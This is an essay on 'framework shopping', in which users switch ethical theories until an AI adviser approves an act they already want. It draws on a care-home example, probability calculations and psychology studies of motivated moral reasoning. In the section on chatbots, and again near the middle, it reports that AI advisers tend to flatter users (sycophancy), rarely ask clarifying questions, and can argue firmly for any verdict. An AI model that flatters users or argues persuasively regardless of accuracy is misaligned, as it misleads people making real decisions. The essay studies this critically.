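# Framework shopping: switching ethical theories until an AI adviser approves

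## What framework shopping is and how an AI adviser makes it easy

Framework shopping is asking an AI adviser for a moral verdict under one ethical theory after another until one permits what the user already wanted to do. An ethical theory, or ethical framework, is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. An AI adviser is any AI system that someone asks what a person ought to do, including general chatbots not built for moral advice. A verdict classifies one action as permitted, required or forbidden under a framework. An endorsement is a verdict that permits or recommends the action the user prefers.

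Framework shopping starts with an action the user already prefers. He asks for a verdict on it, dislikes the answer, and asks again about the same action and the same facts under a different framework, repeating this until one endorses the action. This is shopping because he drops a theory over its verdict, without having found anything wrong with the theory, and stops asking as soon as an answer suits him. Someone who asks for five verdicts and reads them all is not shopping. Neither is someone who gives up a theory after meeting a good argument against it, although from the outside he can look much like a shopper.

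Users may not know at the start which verdict they want. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites coin-flip experiments in which people's feelings about the outcome reflected what they had preferred beforehand, so the coin helped them notice what they wanted. An AI adviser's first verdict can have the same effect. A user who is disappointed to be told that an act is forbidden learns that he was hoping for permission. He can then weigh the verdict or look for one he likes more.

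### Five frameworks and one promise

Five frameworks illustrate how this works. In utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's counted equally. In Kantian deontology, an act is right only if the agent could will its principle as a law for everyone and treats no person merely as a means. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. Care ethics prioritizes the needs of particular people who depend on the agent, and the agent's relationships with them. Social contract theory derives moral rules from what people would agree to, on fair terms, as a basis for living together.

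Suppose a man promised his mother never to move her to a care home. She has become frail and relies on him. An employer abroad offers him a job he badly wants, and he would like to move her into a home and take it. The table gives a plausible verdict under each framework and the order in which he might ask about them.

| Order | Framework | Verdict on moving her | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Kantian deontology | Forbidden | He gave his word and she has relied on it; he could not will that everyone drop such promises when a better offer comes. |
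| 2nd | Care ethics | Forbidden | She depends on him in particular, and the move is the very thing she asked him to spare her. |
| 3rd | Utilitarianism | Permitted, and on a strict reading required | If the home is good, her loss may be smaller than the gain to him and to the people his work would help. |
| Not asked | Virtue ethics | Forbidden | A loyal and grateful son would look hard for work nearer home before he broke his word. |
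| Not asked | Social contract theory | Permitted | People who did not know whether they would be the parent or the child might accept a rule that lets children hand over care once they have secured a decent substitute. |

He begins with Kant because the promise troubles him. He tries care ethics next, perhaps expecting a more lenient answer for a loving son from a theory about relationships. His third question gets him the endorsement he wants, and he ends the conversation. The five theories split three to two against him, but he never finds that out. If he had begun with utilitarianism, he would have stopped after one question, and nobody could have noticed a switch, even if he had been ready to keep asking.

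These verdicts are only plausible. A utilitarian who cares about general trust in promises could forbid the move, and a Kantian might give weight to how much has changed since the man made the promise. The verdicts also depend heavily on facts that only he supplies, such as how good the home is and how much his mother would mind. She could release him from the promise, but she is not part of the conversation.

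### An adviser that takes its principles from the user

In 2018, before chatbots were common, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" close to this man's. According to *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022), the user would first declare his moral commitments. The software would then gather information about his situation and work out which act best fit those commitments, giving advice of the form "if these are your principles then you ought to do x". Moral authorities would set fixed limits beforehand, so that the system would avoid advising killing or stealing, for instance, whatever commitments the user declared.

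Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is impartial, has no emotions, and gives the same answer whenever the case and the criteria are the same. They hoped the adviser would move people towards reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to become more altruistic. If the adviser recommended giving away most of his disposable income, he would have to reconsider his spending or his principle.

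The safeguards in this design do little about framework shopping. The fixed limits don't apply, because moving a parent into a decent care home is nothing like killing or stealing. The promise of consistency holds only while the criteria stay the same, and the son changes them. Because the design encourages users to revise their principles after seeing what follows from them, his switches would look, from the system's side, like the reflection its inventors hoped for.

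Liu and colleagues saw a related danger. They expected people to follow the advice that suited their moral preferences and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". They based this on research on motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want. In one set of studies, people's willingness to act on an AI's judgement depended on whether it matched their political and moral intuitions. Liu and colleagues also described a worse version, in which an adviser learns from the advice its user accepts and offers more of the same, until it repeats the user's own outlook.

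This prediction concerned a system that existed only in theory, and much of the research behind it was about attitudes to matters like climate change and Brexit. It also describes a slightly different act, because the user Liu and colleagues had in mind hears the advice and rejects it, while the son replaces the principle and then follows the advice. He may therefore never have to see himself as ignoring it, which could make framework shopping more comfortable than plain refusal, though this is conjecture.

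However, in the same paper, Liu and colleagues criticise the 2018 proposal for assuming that each person has one stable set of values. They argue that people hold several competing values, that the weight of each shifts with the situation, and that this flexibility is a useful part of moral thinking. If they are right, moving between frameworks is fairly ordinary, and a good adviser should not treat every switch as a sign of bad faith. The problem with the son's procedure would then be mostly what prompts him to switch and where he stops.

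### Choosing a priest, choosing a code

The idea that a person can settle the answer by choosing whom to ask is older than software. Liu and colleagues retell Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going off to fight for a greater cause and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he picks one whose leanings he knows, so he has already half chosen the advice. They quote Sartre as saying that "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice". The young man remains responsible throughout, because he also chooses whether to accept the advice or seek more elsewhere.

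The same holds for choosing a theory. A man who asks what a utilitarian would think, with a fair idea of the answer, is doing what Sartre's young man does when he goes to the priest. But the son in the care-home example doesn't need to know anything about the theories in advance, because he can ask the adviser what each one implies and commit to one only after he has seen the verdict. Sartre's point still applies to him, since the decision remains his even if the adviser said it was permitted.

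A second forerunner is digital ethics shopping by organisations. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, counted more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics issued within two years, and warned of a "market of principles and values". He defined digital ethics shopping as the malpractice of picking, adapting or revising ethical principles from the many on offer to justify what an organisation already does. The organisation should instead change its behaviour to meet a public standard.

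Floridi's definition shares its core with framework shopping, since in both the conduct comes first and the standard second. But a company that adopts a code usually publishes it, so critics can compare the code with the company's conduct, whereas an individual can adopt utilitarianism for an afternoon without telling anyone. Floridi also conceded that much of the variety among AI ethics codes was a matter of wording, while the theories in the table disagree in substance about the mother. His remedy was clear and publicly accepted standards, and he welcomed the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI as the nearest thing to one. That remedy is hard to apply to framework shopping, because no body can issue an agreed standard that settles whether Kant or the utilitarians were right.

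### What a chatbot changes

With a chatbot, the son can switch frameworks by typing one more sentence. Sartre's young man would have had to find a second priest, and the user of the 2018 adviser would have had to go back and declare new principles. Cheng and colleagues make this point about personal questions in general. People once travelled great distances to consult the oracle at Delphi and got an ambiguous answer, while a chatbot is always available and gives a specific answer to a single line of text.

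A user can switch frameworks without knowing any ethical theories. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism can ask "surely what matters is how everyone ends up?", which makes the same switch as "What would a utilitarian say?", and he may not notice that he has changed frameworks. The chatbot is also unlikely to ask what he means. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which language models rarely asked clarifying questions and tended to fill in whatever a vague question left out. Stanford (2026) reported that models often affirm the choices of people who ask about interpersonal dilemmas, so sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users more than the case warrants, may also reduce the number of switches he needs to get approval.

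A human adviser remembers earlier questions. A sister who has said no twice will guess why she is being asked a third time, and she will remember that too. A chatbot can take the earlier verdicts into account only if the conversation or a memory feature preserves them, and the son can always start a new conversation. This kind of privacy seems to matter to people. When Cheng and colleagues asked 52 regular users why they took personal questions to AI, 81% chose its availability, 65% chose that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% chose that it felt less judgmental. A person hoping for a different verdict would also value these things, although none of the answers is about moral theories.

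The same researchers ran an experiment with 520 people, each of whom discussed a real pending decision with a partner. Some knew that the partner was an AI, while others believed it was another participant. Messages that handed over the judgement, for example by asking the partner to decide, made up 20.0% of those sent to the AI and 11.1% of those sent to the supposed human. The supposed human was a language model playing a part, so differences in how the partners wrote may explain some of the gap. The experiment still suggests that people ask a machine for an answer more readily than they ask a person, but it did not test whether they ask a machine again after an answer they dislike.

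### How often people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such requests are in real use. They had a language model sort messages into eight roles, with a further category for everything that was not a subjective personal question. In four of the roles, the user hands the judgement to the AI, and in the other four, the user asks for help in making it. For example, a user who asks "Was my manager unfair?" is requesting a verdict, while one who asks what might bear on whether the manager was fair is requesting considerations. Two expert annotators also sorted a sample of the messages, and their labels agreed substantially with the model's.

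Their largest public source was WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers first removed messages with nothing personal or subjective in them, which left 60,376 prompts in English. Of these, 18% were subjective personal questions, so the share of all chats is much smaller. In ThoughtTrace, a set of 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026, the figure was 38%. When a question called for a normative judgement, users asked the AI for the judgement itself more than 90% of the time in both datasets. When a question was about choosing an action, they asked the AI to choose about 45% of the time. The son's question could be either kind, depending on whether he types "would it be wrong to move her?" or "should I move her?".

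The 52 regular users also donated their chat histories, 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of messages in which they handed over a judgement, decision or piece of writing to the AI rose steadily over that period. As a group, they ranked gathering information for a judgement second among their uses of AI, but it came second from last in the logs. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. If people are this wrong about whether they ask for considerations or for verdicts, their survey answers about whether they shop for frameworks would probably be unreliable too.

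Other estimates vary with what the researchers count. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 45% of 121 participants reported asking a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening messages from WildChat and found that 92 of them, about 0.9%, asked for advice. In 23 of the 92, values central to the request conflicted. Both results can be true because a person can ask for advice every week and still spend nearly all of his messages on other things. The second figure probably underestimates how often people raise moral questions, since it leaves out dilemmas that come up later in a conversation. Ethical theories may also still agree about a case in which two values, such as loyalty and ambition,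 conflict.

This evidence covers only the first step of framework shopping, the request for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues gave each message a single label and did not follow what users did with the answers, so a user who asked under three theories would appear in their data as three requests. Their samples are also unusual because WildChat over-represents heavy users and the donors were English-speaking Americans who already used chatbots for personal matters.

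No published study appears to have let people switch ethical frameworks in an AI adviser and counted the switches. Among the nearest experiments, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varies whether the adviser's decision and reasoning match the user's own. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) varies whether participants discuss a decision about giving in a live chat with an AI, discuss it with another person, or receive no advice. A direct test would have to record what each participant wanted before the first question, log every change of theory and when the participant stopped, and compare these people with others who had no stake in the answer. Psychologists have used part of this design to study people who apply moral principles selectively, but without an AI adviser to supply the principles.

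## Why an endorsement found by switching frameworks is weak evidence

Nobody has yet counted how often users switch frameworks, but we can calculate how likely switching is to produce an endorsement. Suppose each framework permits an act with probability p, independently of the others. If a user tries k frameworks, the chance that all of them forbid the act is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one permits it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

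If p is 0.3, a user who asks one question has a 30% chance of approval. The chance of at least one approval rises to 51% for a user willing to ask two questions, 66% for three and 83% for five. A user who stops at the first endorsement, or after five refusals, asks fewer than three questions on average. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests on random data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

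How much switching helps depends on p, the chance that the adviser approves an act under any one framework. For killing a relative to inherit her house, p might be 0.01, and trying five frameworks would raise the chance of at least one approval to only 5%. For a contested act with a p of 0.1, five frameworks would raise it to 41%. Switching therefore helps much more with contested acts, which people are also likely to want advice about, than with atrocities.

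### What the endorsement is worth

An approval that is easy to get can still be some evidence that an act is acceptable, because frameworks also permit acts that really are acceptable. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the approval is if the act is acceptable than if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the act is acceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the approval.

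Suppose, for illustration, that a framework permits an acceptable act with probability 0.8 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3, and that the user starts from even odds that the act is acceptable. If she picks one framework before she knows its verdict, and it permits the act, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. The odds become 2.67 to 1, a probability of 2.67/3.67, or 73%.

Now suppose she is willing to try five frameworks and remembers afterwards only that one of them permitted the act. If the act is acceptable, she will find an endorsement with probability 1 − 0.2^5, or 0.9997. If it is unacceptable, she will find one with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. Because she was likely to find an endorsement either way, the ratio is only 1.20, and the probability that the act is acceptable is 55%, barely above where she started.

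A full tally of five verdicts is far more informative. Each permission multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and each prohibition multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The number of possible orders for a given tally is the same for both kinds of act, so it cancels. One permission and four prohibitions therefore multiply the odds by (0.8 × 0.2^4)/(0.3 × 0.7^4), or about 0.018. Four permissions and one prohibition multiply them by (0.8^4 × 0.2)/(0.3^4 × 0.7), or about 14.4.

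| What the user knows | Chance of this if the act is acceptable | Chance if it is unacceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the act is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One framework, chosen in advance, permits it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% |
| At least one of five permits it | 0.9997 | 0.832 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Exactly one of five | 0.006 | 0.360 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Exactly two | 0.051 | 0.309 | 0.17 | 14% |
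| Exactly three | 0.205 | 0.132 | 1.55 | 61% |
| Exactly four | 0.410 | 0.028 | 14.4 | 94% |
| All five | 0.328 | 0.002 | 135 | 99% |

"At least one" leaves the probability at 55% while "exactly one" drops it to 2%, because "at least one" covers everything from a lone endorsement to a unanimous one. A user who stops at the first endorsement never learns where in that range her case falls.

Because the user stops at the first endorsement, a successful search always ends in one, so the last verdict alone is very weak evidence. The stopping rule misleads her only if she forgets or leaves out the earlier refusals. The son in the care-home example heard two prohibitions and then a permission, which give a ratio of 0.22 and a probability of 18%. Those numbers would be the same for someone who had planned to ask exactly three questions. On these assumptions, the three verdicts together are evidence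 against the move, even though the last one endorsed it.

By the same logic, if the first framework a would-be shopper tries permits the act, the likelihood ratio is the full 2.67, provided she had no idea what its verdict would be. If she chose that framework because she could foresee its verdict, and would have chosen another otherwise, the ratio is only 1.20, even though she asked just one question. Someone who tries all five frameworks and finds no endorsement has learned a lot, since the ratio is then about 0.002.

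### How far frameworks agree

The assumption of independence is false, since every framework in the care-home table condemns torturing a stranger for fun. If frameworks always agreed, the fifth verdict would repeat the first, so switching would leave the chance of approval at 30% and the ratio for an endorsement at 2.67.

Ethical frameworks are neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. The correlation between them makes shopping for approval harder, but it also makes a full tally of their verdicts weaker evidence. Suppose five frameworks amounted to only two independent opinions. The chance of finding approval for an unacceptable act would fall from 83% to 51%, and the likelihood ratio for "at least one permits it" would rise from 1.20 to 1.88. But the ratio for unanimous approval would fall from 135 to about 7.

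To measure how often ethical theories agree, researchers would need to judge a large set of everyday cases under every theory and calculate an agreement rate for each pair. No such figures appear to exist. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with grading criteria from 53 experts in moral philosophy. A separate part of the benchmark covers 150 scenarios under five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two versions of social contract theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning, 64.8% on utilitarian, 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, the social contract theory that rests on bargaining. These scores can't be used to work out how often the theories agree, because each theory has its own 30 scenarios and the criteria grade a model's reasoning, not its verdict.

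*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found only 13 that tested whether a model could adjust its moral outlook on request.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, and told each model to answer as an ethics expert guided by a particular outlook. Models pulled the lever in 82% of answers under utilitarianism, 80% under virtue ethics, 63% under deontology and 31% under family loyalty. From these averages, utilitarian and deontological answers must have differed at least 19% of the time, the gap between their rates, and agreed at least 45% of the time. Utilitarian and family-loyalty answers must have differed at least 51% of the time. When the choice was between saving a best friend and saving five strangers, 81% of answers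 favoured the friend under family loyalty, compared with 13% under fairness.

Ding and colleagues also found that eight of their ten outlooks fell into three clusters on six test dilemmas. The first cluster was utilitarianism, altruism and virtue ethics, the second was deontology, lawfulness and caution, and the third was family loyalty and egoism. This fits the idea that there are fewer independent opinions than frameworks. However, their paper, *Pull or Not to Pull?*, probably exaggerates disagreement. Trolley cases are designed to make principles conflict, the models had to answer yes or no, and few philosophers would count "safety first" as a theory of right and wrong.

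Agreement also varies between pairs of theories. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a model with consequentialist training (consequentialist theories judge acts by their results) agreed with 72% of a set of statements typical of virtue ethics and 13% of those typical of deontology. These were statements of belief, and people or models that disagree about the theory may still agree about the case.

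Philosophers who favour different ethical theories often agree about what to do in a particular case. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, whose results Maclean's reprinted, 26% of 931 respondents leaned towards deontology, 24% towards consequentialism and 18% towards virtue ethics. Yet 68% would switch the trolley to kill one person instead of five, and only 8% would not. Even if all 71 who would not switch were deontologists, they would be less than a third of the deontologists surveyed. In the 2020 survey, which covered a larger group, 63% favoured switching and 13% opposed it, according to PhilPeople. Theory still makes some difference. In a study of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, described in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, consequentialists endorsed sacrificing one person for others more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists did.

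Some of the disagreement between theories may come from how the user frames the question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) evaluated alternatives to the two options a dilemma offers. GPT-5's alternatives scored 93 out of 100 on deontological criteria, 85 on utilitarian criteria and 89 on virtue ethics criteria. A third option can sometimes satisfy theories that disagree about the first two. A framework shopper is unlikely to hear of such an option because she keeps asking about the act she already prefers.

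If one framework permits a contested act 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five will permit it is probably between 30% and 83%. No published work narrows that range much.

### Whether one verdict is as good as assumed

The assumed 0.8 and 0.3 may also overstate a framework's accuracy. With equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts, they make a framework right 75% of the time. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 100 moral scenarios with reference answers. Models restricted to a single framework were right 53% to 54% of the time. Some scenarios asked for a rating on a five-point scale, where guessing would be right much less than half the time, so these figures can't be used directly in the calculation. If a framework were right 54% of the time on yes-or-no verdicts, with errors equally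 common in both directions, an endorsement from a framework chosen in advance would have a ratio of only 1.17, about the same as the ratio calculated above for an endorsement found by switching.

The reference answers record human judgements, which may be wrong. Still, older evidence suggests that verdicts from single theories carry some information. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) took models that were each trained on one theory and tested them on commonsense moral judgements they had not trained on. All of them beat chance, though their accuracy was fairly low.

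Huang and colleagues found that models did best, at 60.8%, when they worked through four set steps and could use any framework. Models given the steps usually changed their dominant framework from one step to the next. Using several frameworks on one problem therefore seems useful, at least for a model that reasons in an orderly way, but the shopper makes the mistake of choosing which frameworks count by their verdicts.

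A user can't make up for a weak verdict by judging how well the adviser argues for it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels under the same five frameworks as in the care-home table, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. The model became more decisive: on hard cases, reversing the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%, and hedged advice became much rarer. But its accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also used "must" and "should" much more often, and its new style was largely the same whichever framework it was arguing from, so a user who switched frameworks with such an adviser would hear a firm case each time.

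### If frameworks are not evidence

The reasoning so far treats a framework's verdict like a medical test result, as fallible evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on it. Many philosophers would object that ethical theories are rival accounts of what makes acts right. If utilitarianism is true, the Kantian verdict isn't evidence of anything, and adding up endorsements makes little sense.

People who take this view can still be unsure which theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes the most influential proposal for acting under such doubt, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies an act's rating under each theory by her credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose her credence is 30% in utilitarianism and 70% in Kantianism, and an act rates +10 under utilitarianism and −10 under Kantianism.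 Its expected choiceworthiness is 3 − 7, or −4. A shopper who settles on utilitarianism in effect raises her credence in it to 100% and gets +10, although she has learned nothing that makes the theory more likely to be true.

The same paper criticises this proposal because a theory on which the stakes are enormous can dominate the sum. If the utilitarian rating were +30, the act would score +2 despite the lower credence. So a person can have a principled reason to follow a theory she mostly disbelieves. That reason would be the size of the stakes, however, and she would have to accept that same reason when the theory required a sacrifice from her.

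Others deny that there is any moral truth to find, so for them neither calculation measures anything. They can still object to her giving utilitarianism as her reason. If she would have dropped the theory had it forbidden the act, it isn't why she thinks the act is permissible, and citing it is misleading. The people her act affects can also object to being told "I checked, and it's fine", even if they think morality is pure convention, because this suggests a check that could easily have gone the other way.

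### Stretching a single framework

Settling on one framework in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the framework still leaves its user many choices. For example, a woman whose employer has refused her a day off for an old friend's wedding might be thinking of calling in sick.

The Kantian test applies to her maxim, the principle she would be acting on. "When I can't get leave, I will pretend to be ill" fails because if everyone did that, employers would stop believing employees who called in sick, and the pretence would no longer work. "When an old friend marries, I will be there" passes easily. Both maxims describe the same day, but the second leaves out the lie. A Kantian would reply that an honest maxim has to include the means she intends to use, and that lying to her employer treats him merely as a means however she words her maxim. That is a good reply, but an adviser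 can make it only if she mentions the lie.

A utilitarian verdict depends on which consequences she lists. Her friend's happiness and her own may outweigh a slow day at the office. The verdict may change if she also counts the colleague who loses a free day to cover for her and the trust she would lose if someone posted a photograph. She can also choose between versions of the theory. Under act utilitarianism, what matters is the results of this one lie, which might be good on the whole. Under rule utilitarianism, what matters is which rule would have the best results if people generally followed it, and a rule that allowed false sick days would soon ruin sick leave for people who were ill.

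Virtue ethics leaves her to weigh honesty against loyalty to a friend. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) similarly describes a virtue ethicist balancing truthfulness against the virtue of preventing harm. Social contract theory also has more than one version, and Huang and colleagues count two as separate frameworks. In T. M. Scanlon's, whether an act is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, with special attention to the person with the strongest complaint. In David Gauthier's, it depends on what self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. If her shift falls to a temporary worker with no bargaining power, his complaint could count for a lot under Scanlon's version and for very little under Gauthier's.

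Naming a framework doesn't settle which kinds of consideration matter. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) points out that theories in every broad family can accommodate rules, character traits and pleasure, but differ in which they treat as basic. The prompt in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) presupposes such flexibility, since it instructs the model to explore how perspectives within one framework could lead to different judgements.

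The study of alternatives to binary dilemmas gives a little evidence of how much room this leaves. GPT-5's suggestions scored from 76 to 90 depending on which of four utilitarian criteria was used, a wider range than the gap between its average scores on the three theories. The choice of criterion clearly matters, though a score is not a verdict and some criteria may be stricter than others.

Chiu and colleagues had one group of experts write high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned answer to each of 30 dilemmas, and had another group argue for the opposite answer. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. The experts didn't have to keep to one theory, and reasonable people disagree about the dilemmas used. Still, for dilemmas like these, it seems possible to argue competently for either answer.

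AI advisers also make errors. Under deontology, 14% of the answers that Ding and colleagues collected contradicted the accompanying explanation. A user might therefore get a different verdict by asking the same question again under the same theory.

Stretching one theory is more constrained than switching theories, because a stretched verdict may be wrong by the theory's own standards. A Kantian can say that the woman misdescribed her maxim, and a utilitarian can say that she forgot her colleague. If two readings of one theory were independent, trying two descriptions of the maxim would raise the chance of approval from 30% to 51%, as trying a second framework did. The real figure is presumably lower, because two readings of one theory tend to agree more often than two theories do. But even if she had chosen Kant in advance, she could still have found an endorsement by rewording the question.

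## How people choose moral principles to fit a conclusion

A user who switches frameworks until one gives the answer she already wants is engaging in motivated reasoning. Most psychological research on this concerns factual beliefs, such as whether coffee is unhealthy. A few experiments have examined which moral principles people endorse, and these come fairly close to testing framework shopping.

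### Building a case for a wanted conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals a reasoner can have. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate. A directional goal is a desire for a particular answer, and it leads people to use the methods they think most likely to produce that answer.

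People reasoning with a directional goal start with a biased search of memory. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may build a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that her wish affected which memories she recalled, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to. Kunda thought that people search for rules in the same way as they search for facts. A moral principle is one such rule, and a person can think of it when it supports the conclusion they want and ignore it otherwise.

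People also apply lower standards to reasons that support the conclusion they want. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe two ways this may happen. People may accept welcome information quickly but analyse unwelcome information until they find a fault in it. They may also use different standards, as when a voter judges a politician he dislikes by how politicians ought to behave and one he likes by how they actually behave. The son in the care-home example could do both. He might challenge the Kantian verdict by asking whether he really promised his mother anything or only said something to calm her, but never challenge the utilitarian verdict by asking how good the home is.

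The evidence for these steps is uneven, and it is clearest for biased evaluation of information people already have. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that people remember welcome information better, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. People also tend to seek out information that suits them, though they sometimes seek out unwelcome information to rebut it. In framework shopping, it is therefore more certain that a user will judge a welcome verdict leniently than that he will steer towards the framework most likely to give it.

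People stop searching once their case looks good enough. In Kunda's account, they try to construct a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues had proposed that a wish affects only where reasoning stops, and leaves its sequence much the same. Kunda thought a wish could also change which beliefs and rules come to mind. A framework shopper's wish may have both effects. The son picked care ethics because he hoped for a lenient answer, then stopped at utilitarianism because it gave him one.

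The imagined observer also limits what people can believe. People come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda put it, and they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a further limit, which is that experience can contradict false beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks he is a gifted runner will find out at his first race. Moral verdicts rarely face such a test. If the mother settles happily into the home, a Kantian will still say that her son broke his word. So in ethics most of the restraint must come from the imagined observer, and an AI adviser may make that observer much easier to satisfy. On his own, the son would have to think of a principle that permits the move and then argue for it, and he might fail. The adviser gives him both a respectable theory and the argument. If Kunda is right about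 the limit, this should let people talk themselves into more conclusions, though that is an inference from her theory, which she published decades before today's AI chatbots.

### Excusing the person or changing the principle

*Motivated Moral Reasoning* (Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum, 2009) describes two ways people's wishes can affect their moral judgements. Wishes can change how responsible someone seems for an act, or which principle people use to judge it.

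The son could change his view of the facts without mentioning any theory. He might tell himself that the employer's deadline left him no real choice, or that his mother got him to promise when he was in no state to refuse. Under most frameworks, he would then be less to blame. Only switching theories is framework shopping, but he can do both in the same conversation because he supplies the facts. If an adviser stopped him from changing theories, he might give it a different account of the promise.

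### Five studies of principles and politics

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested the second route on American students and some other adults in *The motivated use of moral principles*. In each of five studies, participants read about someone who sacrifices a few innocent people to save more. They rated how far they agreed with consequentialism rather than the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The researchers varied whom the sacrifice harmed. In a preliminary survey of 238 students, 87% had said that a victim's race should make no difference to such a decision, and the same percentage had said this about nationality.

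In Study 1a, 88 students read about a man who throws a large bystander in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that he threw Tyrone Payton to save members of the New York Philharmonic. The other half read that he threw Chip Ellsworth III to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest that Tyrone was Black and Chip was White. Liberals endorsed consequentialism more strongly when Chip died than when Tyrone did. The more conservative students gave about the same answers in both versions.

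Study 1b described a lifeboat that would sink unless someone threw a dying man overboard, and varied only the man's name. Among 176 students and other adults, liberals again favoured consequentialism more when the man was named Chip. When asked whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% of the non-students said no.

The 38 students in Study 2 read both trolley versions, one after the other. Liberals who read the Tyrone version first tended to reject the sacrifice, and then rejected it for Chip too. Those who read the Chip version first were more accepting of both sacrifices. Across all 38 students, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.98, and 24 students scored both the same. All of them wrote that race should not count.

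Study 3 used the Iraq war, then in its early stages. Its 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing that it might kill civilians, though they did not intend those deaths. In one version, American forces attacked insurgents and Iraqi civilians died; in the other, insurgents attacked American forces and American civilians died. This time conservatives endorsed consequentialism more when the dead were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

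In Study 4, the researchers tried to create the preference themselves. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity" and "equal". Each student then read one of the war scenarios. When the victims were Iraqi, those who had seen patriotic words scored 4.17 on the seven-point scale of consequentialism, against 3.59 for the others, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. When the victims were American, the words made no reliable difference.

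| Study | Participants | What varied | Whose principles shifted | p-value of the key result | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 88 | Name of the man pushed, and which orchestra he saved | Liberals | .03 | 6% |
| 1b | 176 | Name of the man thrown overboard | Liberals | .03 | 3% |
| 2 | 38 | Which trolley version came first | Liberals | .03 | Unclear |
| 3 | 144 | Who attacked and whose civilians died | Conservatives | Below .01 | 5% |
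| 4 | 92 | Words seen beforehand, and whose civilians died | Students who saw patriotic words | .05 | 4% |

The last column shows the share of the variation in scores, after setting aside other factors, that came from the combination of scenario with politics or, in Study 4, with the words. The figures are calculated from the test statistics that Uhlmann and colleagues reported, and the effects are modest. Study 2 has no figure because its analysis seems to have treated 76 answers from 38 people as answers from 76 people. Each person's two answers were almost identical, so counting people instead of answers would roughly halve the test statistic, and the result would no longer be significant.

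The other results are also less secure than five successful studies might suggest. Four of the five p-values lie between .03 and .05, just below the usual cut-off, and no direct replication of any of the studies seems to have appeared since 2009. Study 4 also depends on priming, which uses incidental cues to influence later judgements, and other priming results have replicated poorly. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports two attempts to repeat experiments in which cleanliness had made people's moral judgements milder. The original experiments had 40 and 43 participants and found effects of 0.60 and 0.85 standard deviations. The repeats had 208 and 126 participants, and both found effects of about 0.01. Study 4 primed patriotism rather than cleanliness, but its main comparison also rested on only about 40 people.

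### How close this comes to switching frameworks

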